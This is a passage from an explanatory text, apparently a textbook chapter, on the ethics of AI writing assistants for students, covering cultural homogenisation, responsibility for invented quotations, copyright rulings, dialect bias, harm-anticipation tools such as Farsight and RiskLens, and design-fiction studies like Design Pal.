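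The loss of variety affects some groups more than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about topics such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards American styles. When they began to write about a favourite food or festival, the assistant might suggest pizza or Christmas. Both groups worked faster with the assistant, but the Americans gained more, partly because Indian participants had to correct more of the suggestions they accepted.

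A development team could easily miss such effects, because each user may be pleased with the result. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 people wrote very short stories, some with access to story ideas from a model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better on average, and the least creative writers improved most, but the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another. With the writing assistant, a teacher marking thirty essays might be the first to notice the similarity. The team could look for it earlier by comparing essays across users as well as asking each user whether the help was good.

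### Who answers for the result

Suppose the assistant puts an invented quotation from a real town councillor into the student's essay, and the school newspaper prints it. Those who might be responsible are the developer of the language model, the deployer that built the assistant and offered it to schools, and the user who handed in the essay.

The student could be held responsible because she read the text last, put her name on it and could have looked up the quotation. But fluent, confident text gives people little reason to check, and a fifteen-year-old may not know that a model can invent a quotation. Klenk also raises a question of fairness, drawing on work by Porsdam Mann and colleagues on a credit–blame asymmetry, in which people who write with AI can be fully blamed for mistakes but don't get correspondingly full praise for successes. If so, the student would take the blame for the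 invented quotation but get less credit for a good argument because the assistant helped.

The deployer chose to offer the assistant for schoolwork, wrote its instructions and earns money from it. It also sees complaints from many schools, while each student sees only her own essays. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly held the airline responsible after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. This reasoning applies more easily to a company that supplies facts about its own fares than to one whose users ask for essays on any subject.

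Developers can change how the model behaves for everyone, and they usually know the most about how often it makes things up. But they sell a general-purpose product and cannot foresee every use. The deployer may also have removed a safeguard, or the student may have made an accurate sentence false while editing it.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the difficulty of assigning responsibility for what learning machines do in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for what they could know about and control, but the maker of a machine that learns may be unable to predict what it will do. If nobody else could predict it either, it seems that no one is responsible.

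The gap is smaller if people can be held responsible for a risk instead of a particular output. A dog's owner may have to answer for a bite without having ordered it. Similarly, the developer and the deployer could not have known that the assistant would misquote this councillor, but they did know that language models invent quotations and could have reduced the risk, for example by having the assistant flag every quotation it had not traced to a source. If a team listed "invented quotations" as a concern at the concept meeting, it cannot later call them unforeseeable, but failing to make a list should not excuse a team from responsibility for an obvious risk. It is still difficult to assign responsibility for kinds of error that nobody had reason to expect.

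Responsibility can be shared, but dividing it fairly again requires knowing who contributed what. A full history of the conversation would show whether the student asked for a quotation or the assistant added one unprompted, and it could also support a copyright claim. But it might also contain what she wrote about her parents' divorce. A team could instead limit the record to the versions of the essay, with each generated passage marked.

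### Consent and payment for training material

The people whose writing the model learned from also contribute to the essay, without knowing it. Klenk describes this as a concern about consent, ownership and the extraction of value from people who receive little or no compensation. The concern about data is old, but imitation makes it more serious because writers can recognise something of their own style in the output.

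In the United States, much of the legal argument is about fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Two federal judges in California ruled on it within days of each other in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and likened the fear of competing works raised by the writers who sued to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In Kadrey v. Meta, Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because teaching children to write does not give everyone a tool for producing countless competing books. He still ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had not presented enough evidence of harm to their market.

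Alsup also held that fair use did not cover the pirated books Anthropic kept in a permanent library. The company later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Payment after the fact compensates authors but is not consent, and some might have refused at any price.

The law remains unsettled. Outside parties filed 52 briefs while a federal court in New York was considering whether to decide the copyright litigation against OpenAI without a trial, according to Harfield's November 2026 article on that litigation for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights-holders. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that claimants filed eight more AI copyright lawsuits that month.

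The team behind the writing assistant did not choose the model's training material, but it can ask a supplier about that material before committing. It has more control over how its own users' work is used. If the company wants to improve the assistant by training it on students' essays, it faces the same questions of consent and payment, and these students are minors who may have had no choice about using the product.

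### Bias in judging creative work

The assistant also comments on essays, and what it learned from other people's writing affects what it treats as good. One reason for concern comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, in which Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models passages in African American English and in standardised American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and asked about the people who might have written them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback made the models' explicit statements about Black people more positive but did not remove the dialect bias.

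The experiments did not involve essay feedback, so they do not show that an assistant would mark such a student down. But an assistant with the same bias might call her argument less convincing or her dialogue unnatural when they are only unfamiliar.

Advice about style requires some preferences, so removing them all would not be a sensible remedy. Klenk distinguishes biases that support valuable practices, such as a distinctive style, from those that perpetuate injustice. Klenk also notes that generative AI can help people who are not writing in their first language separate the quality of their ideas from their skill in expressing them. A student may want standard English for a job application and her own dialect for a story about her grandmother. The team could have the assistant ask which she wants before correcting her, and test its comments by submitting the same argument in several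 dialects.

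## Foreseeing harms from stakeholders and past incidents

The team behind the writing assistant can learn about flattery, biased feedback and lost practice from research on other products, but they cannot tell from it which of these problems their own product will cause, or for whom. To make a good guess before release, they can write down what people will use the assistant for, list everyone it could affect, and ask how each might be harmed. Several research groups have built tools that use language models or records of past incidents to do parts of this work.

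### From a list of uses to a ranking

The team begins by listing the assistant's uses. In *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) advise developers to write down a model's intended use and the specific harmful or inappropriate uses they do not intend. The assistant's intended uses include commenting on a draft and helping a student begin. Students might also hand in a generated essay as their own, have the assistant write something cruel about a classmate, or confide in it late at night. Confiding is hardly misuse, but it belongs on the list too because the company did not plan for it.

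For each use, the team lists the direct and indirect stakeholders and asks what could go wrong for them. A list of harm types can remind people of possibilities they would otherwise miss. Smith and colleagues sort harms into five groups:

- representational harms, such as stereotyping a social group
- allocative harms, such as losing an opportunity or money
- quality-of-service harms, where a system works less well for some groups
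- interpersonal harms, such as privacy violations or emotional distress
- societal harms, such as misinformation or environmental damage

When it reaches the third group, a team that had thought only about cheating might realise that the assistant could give worse comments to students who write in a dialect.

The team then rates each harm and ranks the results. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, collected methods for choosing among early ideas. One of them, the risk assessment matrix, orders risks by how severe and how likely they are. For the writing assistant, part of the list might look like this, with invented ratings:

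| Stakeholder | Situation | Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student (direct) | Tells the assistant she has stopped eating | A reply that encourages her | High | Low |
| Student (direct) | Asks for a full draft the night before a deadline | Lost practice in building an argument | Medium | High |
| Parent (indirect) | Comes up in a chat that the memory keeps | Family details reach the school | High | Low |
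| Classmate (indirect) | Writes without the assistant | A lower mark than classmates who used it | Medium | Medium |

If high, medium and low count as 3, 2 and 1, multiplying severity by likelihood gives lost practice a score of 2 × 3 = 6 and the dangerous reply a score of 3 × 1 = 3. Few people would want to deal with lost practice first. Multiplying the ratings treats rough labels as measurements and lets a common, moderate harm outrank a rare, severe one. The team could add a rule that every harm rated high in severity gets a safeguard, however unlikely it seems.

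Designers have doubts about such numbers. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, originally put a seven-point slider on each of their cards about values and harms. Of the 30 designers they surveyed, 21 questioned the scores, and one asked, "What's the difference between a 5 and a 6 on Trust?" The researchers removed the sliders. Rough ratings may still help because they expose disagreement. If the engineer writes "low" and the former teacher writes "high", the reasons they give each other will probably be more useful than the average rating.

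Jung and colleagues found that AI professionals were open to weighing ethical risks alongside commercial ones when choosing what to build. They wanted a team to be able to compare 10 to 20 ideas in at most two hours, which leaves 6 to 12 minutes for each. That might be enough time to choose an assistant that only comments on essays over one that also drafts them, but not to consider how each idea could affect every stakeholder.

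### Checking whether the model can do the job

The likelihood of harm depends partly on how well the model performs. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) compare the performance a task requires with the performance developers can realistically achieve. Speech recognition with some errors is good enough for voicemail, since people can usually work out what the caller meant, but not for a court transcript, where the exact words matter.

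A single product can include some tasks where errors do little harm and others where they do more. If the writing assistant suggests ten essay topics and several are poor, the student can ignore those. But an invented quotation can mislead her teacher and everyone else who reads the essay. The team could therefore decide at the concept stage to keep the topic suggestions and drop the quotations.

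Saxena and colleagues developed their method from 774 cases. They began with 478 cases of harm from two incident databases and the research literature, merged similar ones into 261, and added 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. The widely used applications are useful because researchers cannot learn from failures alone how they differ from products that work. Five researchers labelled possible causes, such as poor data, and grouped them in weekly meetings over a year. They arranged the resulting factors in seven matrices that mark high-risk combinations.

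About 28 outside researchers and practitioners gave feedback, and the team tried the matrices on six case studies. The team did these analyses itself, so it is uncertain whether a product team would reach similar conclusions about an idea that nobody has built. The method also leaves out deliberate misuse, in which the system may do exactly what the user wants, as when a student hands in a generated essay as her own.

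### Grids of stakeholders and failures

When teams brainstorm harms, they tend to list several for the obvious user and none for anyone else. An ethical matrix reduces this risk by giving each stakeholder a row and each problem a column, so the team has a cell to fill for every combination. Tantalaki and colleagues trace the technique to assessments of biotechnology in food production. In a matrix for the writing assistant, the cell for "teacher" and "invented quotation" might prompt the team to consider how long a teacher would need to check the sources in thirty essays.

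The tool AHA! (Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to generate examples of harm for each stakeholder. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports that AHA! was designed for classifiers and that its creators evaluated it by interviewing responsible-AI researchers. Such interviews can show whether experts find the examples useful, but not whether the examples help developers foresee more harms. It is also easier to list the ways a classifier can fail than the ways a chatbot can, because there are fewer of them.

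ECHO, the framework by Tantalaki and colleagues, organizes harms in a table with a column for each of five types of bias, such as training data that underrepresent part of the population. The researchers tested it on disease diagnosis and hiring. For each combination of bias and stakeholder, they wrote a short scenario with help from a language model. Each of 251 students judged two scenarios, choosing up to two harms from a list, and ChatGPT-4 judged all the scenarios. Each cell of the table lists the harms that at least half of the respondents chose, or the most popular ones if none reached half.

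Many of the results are unsurprising. When the diagnostic model was too simple for its task, 80% of respondents chose damage to the patient's health. When developers had tested a hiring system on unrepresentative data, 72% chose lost opportunities for the applicant. Less obviously, when a diagnostic system used a poor stand-in for what it was supposed to measure, 63% thought it would deny groups of patients the chance to define their own identity.

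The statistical support for links between particular biases and harms is weak, partly because only about 16 people judged each scenario. For eight combinations of domain and stakeholder, Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the harms respondents chose varied with the type of bias. Five combinations met a lenient threshold of p < 0.10, but only one would have met the usual 0.05. Within those five, they highlighted 23 of 205 pairs of bias and harm as unusually common, but about ten would have met the criterion by chance. Some respondents also chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence.

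Most of the students studied computer science, and they had to imagine the position of a hospital or a hiring company. They may have known more about being a patient or a job applicant. For the writing assistant, the team could ask real teachers and students to fill in the matrix. The matrix would also need different columns, because attachment and flattery do not fit well under any of the five biases. Columns such as "agrees with a weak argument" and "remembers something private" would suit a conversational product better.

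### Reminders inside the design tool

A matrix helps only if people use it. Writers, lawyers and others without AI training can now build a prototype by writing instructions for an existing language model, and they may never see a harm assessment form. Farsight therefore shows its warnings in the tool where they write those instructions.

Suppose a developer writes a prompt for an English-to-French translator. Farsight converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning and looks for news articles with similar numbers in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. A warning symbol appears beside the prompt. Clicking it opens a sidebar with the related articles, along with possible uses and harms drafted by a language model. The developer can then open and edit a branching diagram that leads from uses to stakeholders to harms.

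Wang and colleagues first tested early designs with ten Google employees, who each brought a prompt they had recently written. Three of the four participants with responsible-AI expertise said they usually considered harms while writing prompts, but none of the six without it said so. We can't infer from ten people at one company how common this is elsewhere, but the result supports putting reminders where non-experts will see them. Participants rated generated use cases as more helpful (4.1 on average) than related incidents (3.3) or a feed of the latest incidents (2.4).

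A later evaluation measured how well 42 people who build AI prototypes could identify a prompt's potential harms on their own after using Farsight, and how useful and usable they found it compared with existing resources. They became better at identifying harms, preferred Farsight to the other resources, paid more attention to end users, and thought beyond immediate harms. Testing them without the tool was sensible, because a longer list made with Farsight open might only show that they had copied its suggestions. Getting better at identifying harms does not guarantee better products, though, and Farsight does not help developers reduce the harms they find.

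The AI concept envisioning toolkit also works in software designers already use, but it contains no AI, because its creators worried that designers would hand over judgements they should make themselves. It began as a website, but most of the designers surveyed were reluctant to leave their usual tools for it, so the researchers moved it to FigJam, an online whiteboard. The toolkit has three parts: a library of eight things AI can do, such as "forecast" or "generate", 24 cards that connect a human value with possible harms, and a blank map for setting two values against each other.

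Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues then watched 12 designers use it. Some worked on an AI product to support students' well-being and schoolwork. One of them had sketched a feature that suggests breaks when it detects stress. After placing the "autonomy" card next to "creativity support", the designer realised the feature took a choice away from the student and restructured the whole concept.

Designers who saw the harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 major revisions, compared with 1.84 among those who saw them later. But designers worked through the materials in their own way, so those who picked up the cards early may have been more willing to change their minds. All 12 had the toolkit, and the study did not compare them with designers who spent the same time thinking without it.

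Harms may also be an easier starting point than values. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 designers to build a concept around a value of their choice. The designers were better at recognising possible harms than at describing how the concept would fulfil the value. A team designing an assistant for students might get further by asking how it could undermine a student's independence than by asking what independence means.

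### How RiskLens ranks past incidents

Farsight finds incidents by the similarity of their text, but two products can fail in the same way even if their descriptions share few words. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) therefore also compares the products' features. It uses 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 products from the website Product Hunt.

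OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned each product and incident one value for each of eight features, including the type of technology, the application domain and the target users. It also rated the relevance of incidents to products, for 50,000 pairs. Each pair received a rating from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as contextual relevance and practical implementability. The researchers turned the ratings into a label between 0 and 1:

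y = (mean rating − 1) / 4

For example, ratings of 5, 4, 4, 5, 3 and 3 have a mean of 4, so the label is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. A pair rated 1 on everything gets 0, and a pair rated 5 on everything gets 1.

A separate ranking model learns to predict these labels. Its score for a product and an incident is:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for a feature and 0 otherwise. Each weight β determines how much the match counts. The model adds the weighted matches, the weighted text similarity and a constant, b. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

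The following example scores two imaginary incidents for the writing assistant. In one, a study chatbot gave university students false references. In the other, a companion chatbot encouraged a teenager to stop eating. The weights are invented, and the example uses three features instead of eight.

| Term | Invented weight | Study chatbot | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same technology type | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
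| Same application domain | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same target users | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Text similarity | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Constant b | – | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | – | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Score after the sigmoid | – | 0.60 | 0.48 |

For the study chatbot, the total is 1.2 + 1.0 + 0 + (0.5 × 0.4) − 2.0 = 0.4. If GPT-4o had labeled that pair 0.75, the score of 0.60 would be too low, and training would adjust the weights to bring the score closer to the label.

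The companion chatbot ranks lower because it belongs to a different domain, even though its failure is the more serious warning. RiskLens shows five incidents by default, so a small difference in score can decide whether the team sees a particular incident. In the model that Tang and colleagues trained, technology type had the largest feature weight (1.18) and interaction modality, such as text or voice, had the smallest (0.49). A team concerned about the effects of conversation might also want to search for incidents involving other chatbots.

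With each incident, RiskLens presents a generated scenario of how something similar could happen in the new product. It also gives estimates of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which the user can change, and suggests ways to reduce the risk.

### What the win rates measure

Tang and colleagues compared their ranking model with a simpler method that uses text similarity alone. Each method listed five incidents for each of 50 products that were not in the training data. GPT-4o compared the two incidents at each position and picked the more relevant one, without being told which method had chosen each. The ranking model won 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%), and 85.3% on products from the following twenty months.

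GPT-4o therefore assigned the features, supplied the training labels and judged the result. The ranking model was trained to predict GPT-4o's labels, while the method it was compared with was not. The win rate is good evidence that the ranking model learned to predict which incidents GPT-4o would judge relevant, even for new products, but weaker evidence that those incidents are relevant. If GPT-4o gives too much weight to superficial resemblance, the ranking model will learn to do the same, and GPT-4o will score it higher for doing so.

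One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, and a second researcher verified those judgements. If that rate held for all the comparisons, and GPT-4o had favoured the ranking model in every disagreement, a person would still have preferred the model's choice about 72% of the time (86.2 − 14). The model's advantage over text similarity is therefore probably real, although people outside the project would have made better judges.

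Text similarity was also a weak baseline. For an email marketing tool, the ranking model returned an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while text similarity returned one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge. Outperforming text similarity does not show that the model found the most useful of the 2,034 incidents, or that a team would foresee more harms with it.

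A study with 21 graduate students and researchers came closer to answering that question. Participants drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. One said their judgement had begun as "just like a gut feeling" and that the incident reports helped them justify it. But the study had no control group, no independent rater assessed the plans, and people who spend up to two hours on a task will often prefer their second attempt.

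The participants also pointed out factors that RiskLens did not account for, such as children and other vulnerable groups, differences in national law, and safeguards already in place. Tang and colleagues added 13 features in response and retrained the model, which then won 224 of 245 comparisons with text similarity, or 91.4%. The increase from 86.2% does not establish that the new model is better than the old one, because the researchers had also rewritten GPT-4o's judging criteria to reflect the participants' concerns and did not have GPT-4o compare the two models directly.

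Some of the new features have low weights in the retrained model. A match on vulnerable groups has a weight of 0.19 and a match on country has 0.09, compared with 0.84 for deployment setting. Participants influenced which features RiskLens compares, but the training labels determined the weights. A team designing a product used by fifteen-year-olds might reasonably want a much higher weight on vulnerable groups.

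### Generic lists and harms without precedent

A language model can quickly list twenty harms, but many of them would fit any product. People also write generic lists. Wang and colleagues cite analyses finding that the impact statements AI researchers wrote for the NeurIPS conference often mentioned privacy and bias without going into specifics. A team building a writing assistant can't test a concern as vague as "the assistant may be biased," but it can test whether the assistant corrects the dialect in a student's story about her grandmother.

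Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, had GPT-4o write stories about harm from a simple prompt and then rate them. It rated only 2% as concrete and 35% as surprising. The researchers then built a longer process that combines types of harm with stakeholders, including people a team might overlook. It prompts the model to avoid stories like its earlier ones, then favours the most unusual results and adds detail. All the resulting stories were rated concrete and 78% surprising, but the share rated relevant fell from 98% to 89%. Some were too dramatic to relate to, so a team using such a process would still need to discard the far-fetched ones.

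Incident matching avoids vagueness because each case is a specific event. But it can return only failures that have already happened and been reported, and incident databases tend to miss slow or private harms, such as a student gradually losing the ability to plan an essay.

New kinds of product make this worse. In the RiskLens data, the share of products classed as autonomous agents rose from 1% in the earlier period to 18% in the later one. GPT-4o had to choose one value from a fixed list for every feature, so it put each new product in an existing category, whether or not it fit. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that filling in every feature does not prove the categories are adequate.

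Incidents from other fields can partly make up for missing precedents. For a digital wallet called Fryda, RiskLens suggested a case in which users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, could see other people's private conversations. The products do different things, but both store private information. Tang and colleagues suggest asking what made a failure possible, whether the same conditions exist in the new product, and what would prevent a similar outcome. The writing team could ask these questions about the Character.AI case even though no homework assistant had leaked a student's conversations. For a harm unlike anything in the records, the team would have to rely on imagination and people who know the setting.

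### Developers who see nothing to look for

These methods also need people willing to use them. Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance team had prepared templates, training and coaching on responsible AI. Most of the data scientists ignored the material. One skipped the fairness section, and another team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none.

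The researchers suspect that news coverage contributes to this attitude. Developers who hear mostly about race and gender bias may conclude that a project has no ethical problems if it does not obviously involve race or gender. The observations come from a single organisation, and the professionals who worked with Jung and colleagues were much more receptive. But people who agree to take part in a study on responsible AI are probably more interested in the subject than their coworkers, and the same may be true of those who tested Farsight and RiskLens.

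Nahar and colleagues tried to reach the others with "sticky stories", short invented accounts of severe and unexpected harm from the developer's own system. In one example, maintenance software postpones repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift eventually breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it. Someone who thinks of lift maintenance as purely technical might not expect this harm.

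To test the stories, the researchers advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. The 29 participants, most of them not already advocates of responsible AI, looked for harms in their own projects. Each participant completed one task without stories, then a second task on a different aspect of fairness with either plain or sticky stories.

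| Average per person | Plain-story group | Sticky-story group |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms found in the first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms found in the second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the plain-story group had the same practice and found no more harms the second time. But some of the extra harms might have come straight from the stories, and thinking aloud in front of a researcher could have made participants more diligent. The gain was also small, at about one more harm per person.

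This way of getting attention has a drawback, because the process ends by choosing the two most severe stories without considering how likely they are. A story in which the writing assistant's reply puts a student in hospital would probably hold a developer's attention better than one about thirty students who slowly stop planning their own essays. The team could open a meeting with the hospital story to get sceptical colleagues involved, then have them rate the likelihood of each harm separately.

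## Design fiction: asking people to react to a system that does not exist yet

Nahar and colleagues wrote their sticky stories to make developers think about harm. In design fiction, researchers instead write stories for people who might one day use a system, and study how they respond. This lets researchers learn from people who have no experience of the system to report. For example, a student who has never used an assistant with a long memory can read about a girl whose assistant brings up her parents' divorce while helping with a personal essay, and say what the girl should do next.

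### Origins in science fiction

The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling introduced the term "design fiction" in his 2005 book *Shaping Things*. In a 2012 interview with Slate, he defined it as the "deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". A diegetic prototype is an object that exists and works inside a story. The story shows somebody using the object on an ordinary day, perhaps with a result they did not want. Readers who suspend disbelief think about what it would be like to live with the object rather than whether anyone could build it.

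Michael Muller and Q. Vera Liao, then at IBM Research, proposed in 2017 that researchers use such stories to study the ethics of AI. In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) describe a gap they saw in existing work. Some AI researchers were writing rules into systems based on ethical theories such as utilitarianism. Others were collecting people's choices in standard dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills fewer people. A company can't learn from either approach what parents want from a childcare robot.

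Liao and Muller suggest four ways to use a story. Researchers can show people a finished story and ask which values the technology supports or undermines. They can invite people to change the plot, an idea from Augusto Boal's street theatre, where passers-by rewrote a scene until it ended the way they preferred. They can leave a gap at an important decision for people to fill, or have a group write a story together.

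In one story the researchers wrote, two parents returning to work order a robot nanny online. They copy the settings their friends chose, then start adjusting options such as personality, skin colour and gender. The participant writes what the parents choose. Six volunteers did interviews or writing tasks with stories like this, while participants in a short workshop drew up the shop's list of options instead. Some of the values that came up were general, such as trust, and others were particular to childcare, such as passing on a family's language and habits. Interviews were better at bringing out people's reasons, while people who wrote went further into what happened afterwards.

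Participants did not always accept the choice they were given. In another story, the owner of an apple orchard had to decide between robot pickers and migrant workers. Participants suggested other arrangements, such as hiring people for the most expensive varieties and using robots for the rest, which they could not have done in a survey that offered only the two options.

The writing assistant's team could stop its own story at the point where the assistant suggests the divorce as an essay topic, then ask students to continue it. If several students have the girl agree on the condition that her teacher never sees the conversation, the team would learn that privacy from teachers matters to them. It might not learn this by asking students whether they worry about privacy.

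### How two drawing programs became Design Pal

Rezwana and Maher took up design fiction after their 38-person drawing experiment, in which people found an AI more reliable when it talked. They thought co-creating with an AI was still an abstract idea to most people and that films and novels rarely showed it. Rezwana (2023) reports the study that followed in *Towards Designing Engaging and Ethical Human-Centered AI Partners for Human-AI Co-Creativity*.

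Its story, Design Pal, extends two real programs, Creative PenPal from the drawing experiment and the similar Creative Sketching Partner. Both pick images that resemble the designer's drawing in meaning or appearance. Design Pal does this too, which keeps the story believable, but it also converses like a person. Rezwana took the story's structure from an earlier design fiction about an AI that writes code with software engineers.

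The story is two pages long. A student called Jessie uses Design Pal for a class assignment in which all students must do their own design. Rezwana planted several provocations, meaning details intended to make readers stop and object:

- It is unclear who owns the finished design.
- Design Pal draws on public data to find its sketches.
- It collects visual, biometric and personal data about the user.
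- It strikes up personal conversations.
- It is judgemental and wants to take over the design.

Eighteen people took part, with an average age of 28. Half rated themselves as knowing a lot about AI, ethics or both. Participants first read the story on their own and answered 12 open questions about it. *User Perspectives of the Ethical Dilemmas of Ownership, Accountability, Leadership*, Rezwana and Maher's shorter account of the same study, gives some of the wording. The questions included whether Jessie or Design Pal should own the design, whether the user, the AI or both equally should lead, and whether Design Pal was breaking the rule that students do their own work. At the end of the survey, participants could change any part of the story and name issues the questions had left out.

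Participants then joined one of three focus groups, which lasted about 90 minutes. One had four experts and four non-experts, one had four experts, and one had six non-experts. This let Rezwana hear experts and non-experts both together and separately. Discussion began with the questions that had produced mixed or provocative answers, reworded to cover co-creative AI in general.

Rezwana used thematic analysis on the answers, labelling passages of text and grouping the labels into themes. The surveys yielded 53 labels and the discussions 65, and both sets led to the same themes.

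### What the participants thought

| View | Participants (of 18) |
|---|---|
| User consent is necessary for collecting, storing and using data | 18 |
| Co-creative AI is a tool | 15 |
| Uncomfortable with the AI collecting visual, biometric or other data | 14 |
| The user should own the result | 13 |
| Uneasy about the AI's human-like manner | 12 |
| The user should control the creative process | 10 |
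| The AI should delete the data after each session | 7 |

These counts include only people who expressed a view, mostly in open discussion, so the remaining participants did not necessarily disagree. For example, ten people wanted the user in control. Of the other eight, some preferred equal leadership, and one wanted users to choose each time.

The conditions participants attached to their views are more useful to a designer than the totals. Most of those who disliked data collection would accept it if it clearly improved the help they got and they kept control of the data. They were more comfortable with an AI that analysed something on the spot than with one that stored it for later. They also wanted to know the purpose of each request, and one participant doubted that users would understand how their data might be used even after giving informed consent. This suggests that the writing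 assistant should ask permission and explain why when it is about to store something, instead of relying on one agreement at sign-up.

Participants also said ownership should depend on how much each side contributed, who led the work and who would take responsibility for it. Four of those who favoured the user still wanted the AI's help acknowledged. A few would have given the AI ownership of the design because it worked more efficiently, although US copyright law does not allow this.

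The discomfort with Design Pal's manner was also limited. Several participants mentioned the uncanny valley, the unease people feel about something almost but not quite human. They accepted small talk about the task but found remarks about Jessie's personal life unnecessary or intrusive. One pointed out that some people are more comfortable talking to an AI than to other people. Participants in the group's earlier drawing experiment had liked a talking AI, so the reaction probably depends on how human-like the AI is and what it talks about.

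### Tool or partner

Many of the participants' other answers depended on whether they thought of the AI as a tool or a partner. Four of them compared it to a calculator, which people don't share credit with or blame for their own mistakes. Participants who thought of co-creative AI this way could quickly assign both ownership and responsibility to the user. Both questions were harder for those who considered it a collaborator. One participant said it would be much more difficult to decide who was accountable if the AI were an independent entity.

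The AI's manner could move people from one view to the other. While answering the survey, one participant kept looking for a name or pronoun for Design Pal and wondered whether it was a program or more like a person. A team that gives the writing assistant a name and personality may therefore change whom students hold responsible for a bad essay.

Rezwana concludes that seeing AI as a tool gives people a false sense of security, while seeing it as a partner leads them to think of more concerns. The study offers only limited support for this. In Rezwana and Maher's shorter account, nine participants brought up the influence of such labels, and four said the label changed how they saw the AI. But everyone read the same story, so nobody compared the answers of people who had read about a "tool" with those of people who had read about a "partner". Researchers could easily run that test by changing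 a few words in half the copies.

One participant used a similar argument to dismiss the concerns altogether: "Probably after 20 or 30 years, maybe there will be smart AI". The participant may have been thinking of a fully independent AI, but much of what Design Pal does, such as talking fluently about someone's work and supplying pictures for it, became ordinary within a few years. In Sterling's terms, the story failed to suspend this reader's disbelief. A team should not drop a concern because participants think the technology is far off, especially if it plans to release the product next year.

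### Concerns that participants raised themselves

Rezwana reports that two themes, accountability and the choice between tool and partner, came from unsolicited remarks. The survey had partly prompted the first by asking whether Design Pal was breaking the rule about students' own work, a question that encourages people to think about blame. But participants went far beyond what they were asked.

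Some held the developers responsible if the AI did something unlawful. One objected that developers do not fully determine what such a system produces, since its output also depends on the training data and the user. Others thought Jessie was responsible because Design Pal could not take the rules of the assignment into account unless she entered them. Another participant asked who should get the grade. For the writing assistant, these remarks raise a practical question that the company could easily overlook, which is how the assistant will get information about what a particular teacher allows.

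Participants were also concerned about how Design Pal judged Jessie's work. They wanted constructive comments, and some worried that the AI would judge creative work by the standards of the culture that dominated its training data. One asked who would see the evaluation, and whether Design Pal would tell everyone that Jessie was not good at design. The writing team might have considered whether the assistant's comments were fair, but not that a teacher, or next year's teacher, might read them.

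### When participants write the story

Readers of Design Pal responded to events that a researcher had invented. Other studies let participants invent more of the fiction, which gives researchers less control over the topics but makes it easier for unexpected concerns to appear.

*Anticipatory Technology Ethics Reflection by Eliciting Creative AI Imaginaries* uses invented research abstracts as design fiction. The format suits people who work with creative AI because an abstract is short and has to explain what the technology is and how someone studied it. The abstracts prompted five kinds of discussion, with the nature of creativity and the role of AI in society especially prominent. Those subjects are broad, so a team would need to do more work to reach a decision about a particular product.

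For *Hopeful Failure*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) ran two online workshops with 10 Black American participants, all of whom had used AI tools. They asked the participants to imagine a world where people and AI live together in harmony, and to write stories about it together. The procedure, "Exquisite Tellings", adapts a Surrealist drawing game in which each player adds to a figure without seeing all of it. One person wrote the beginning of a story, another the climax and another the end, and each could see only part of what the others had written.

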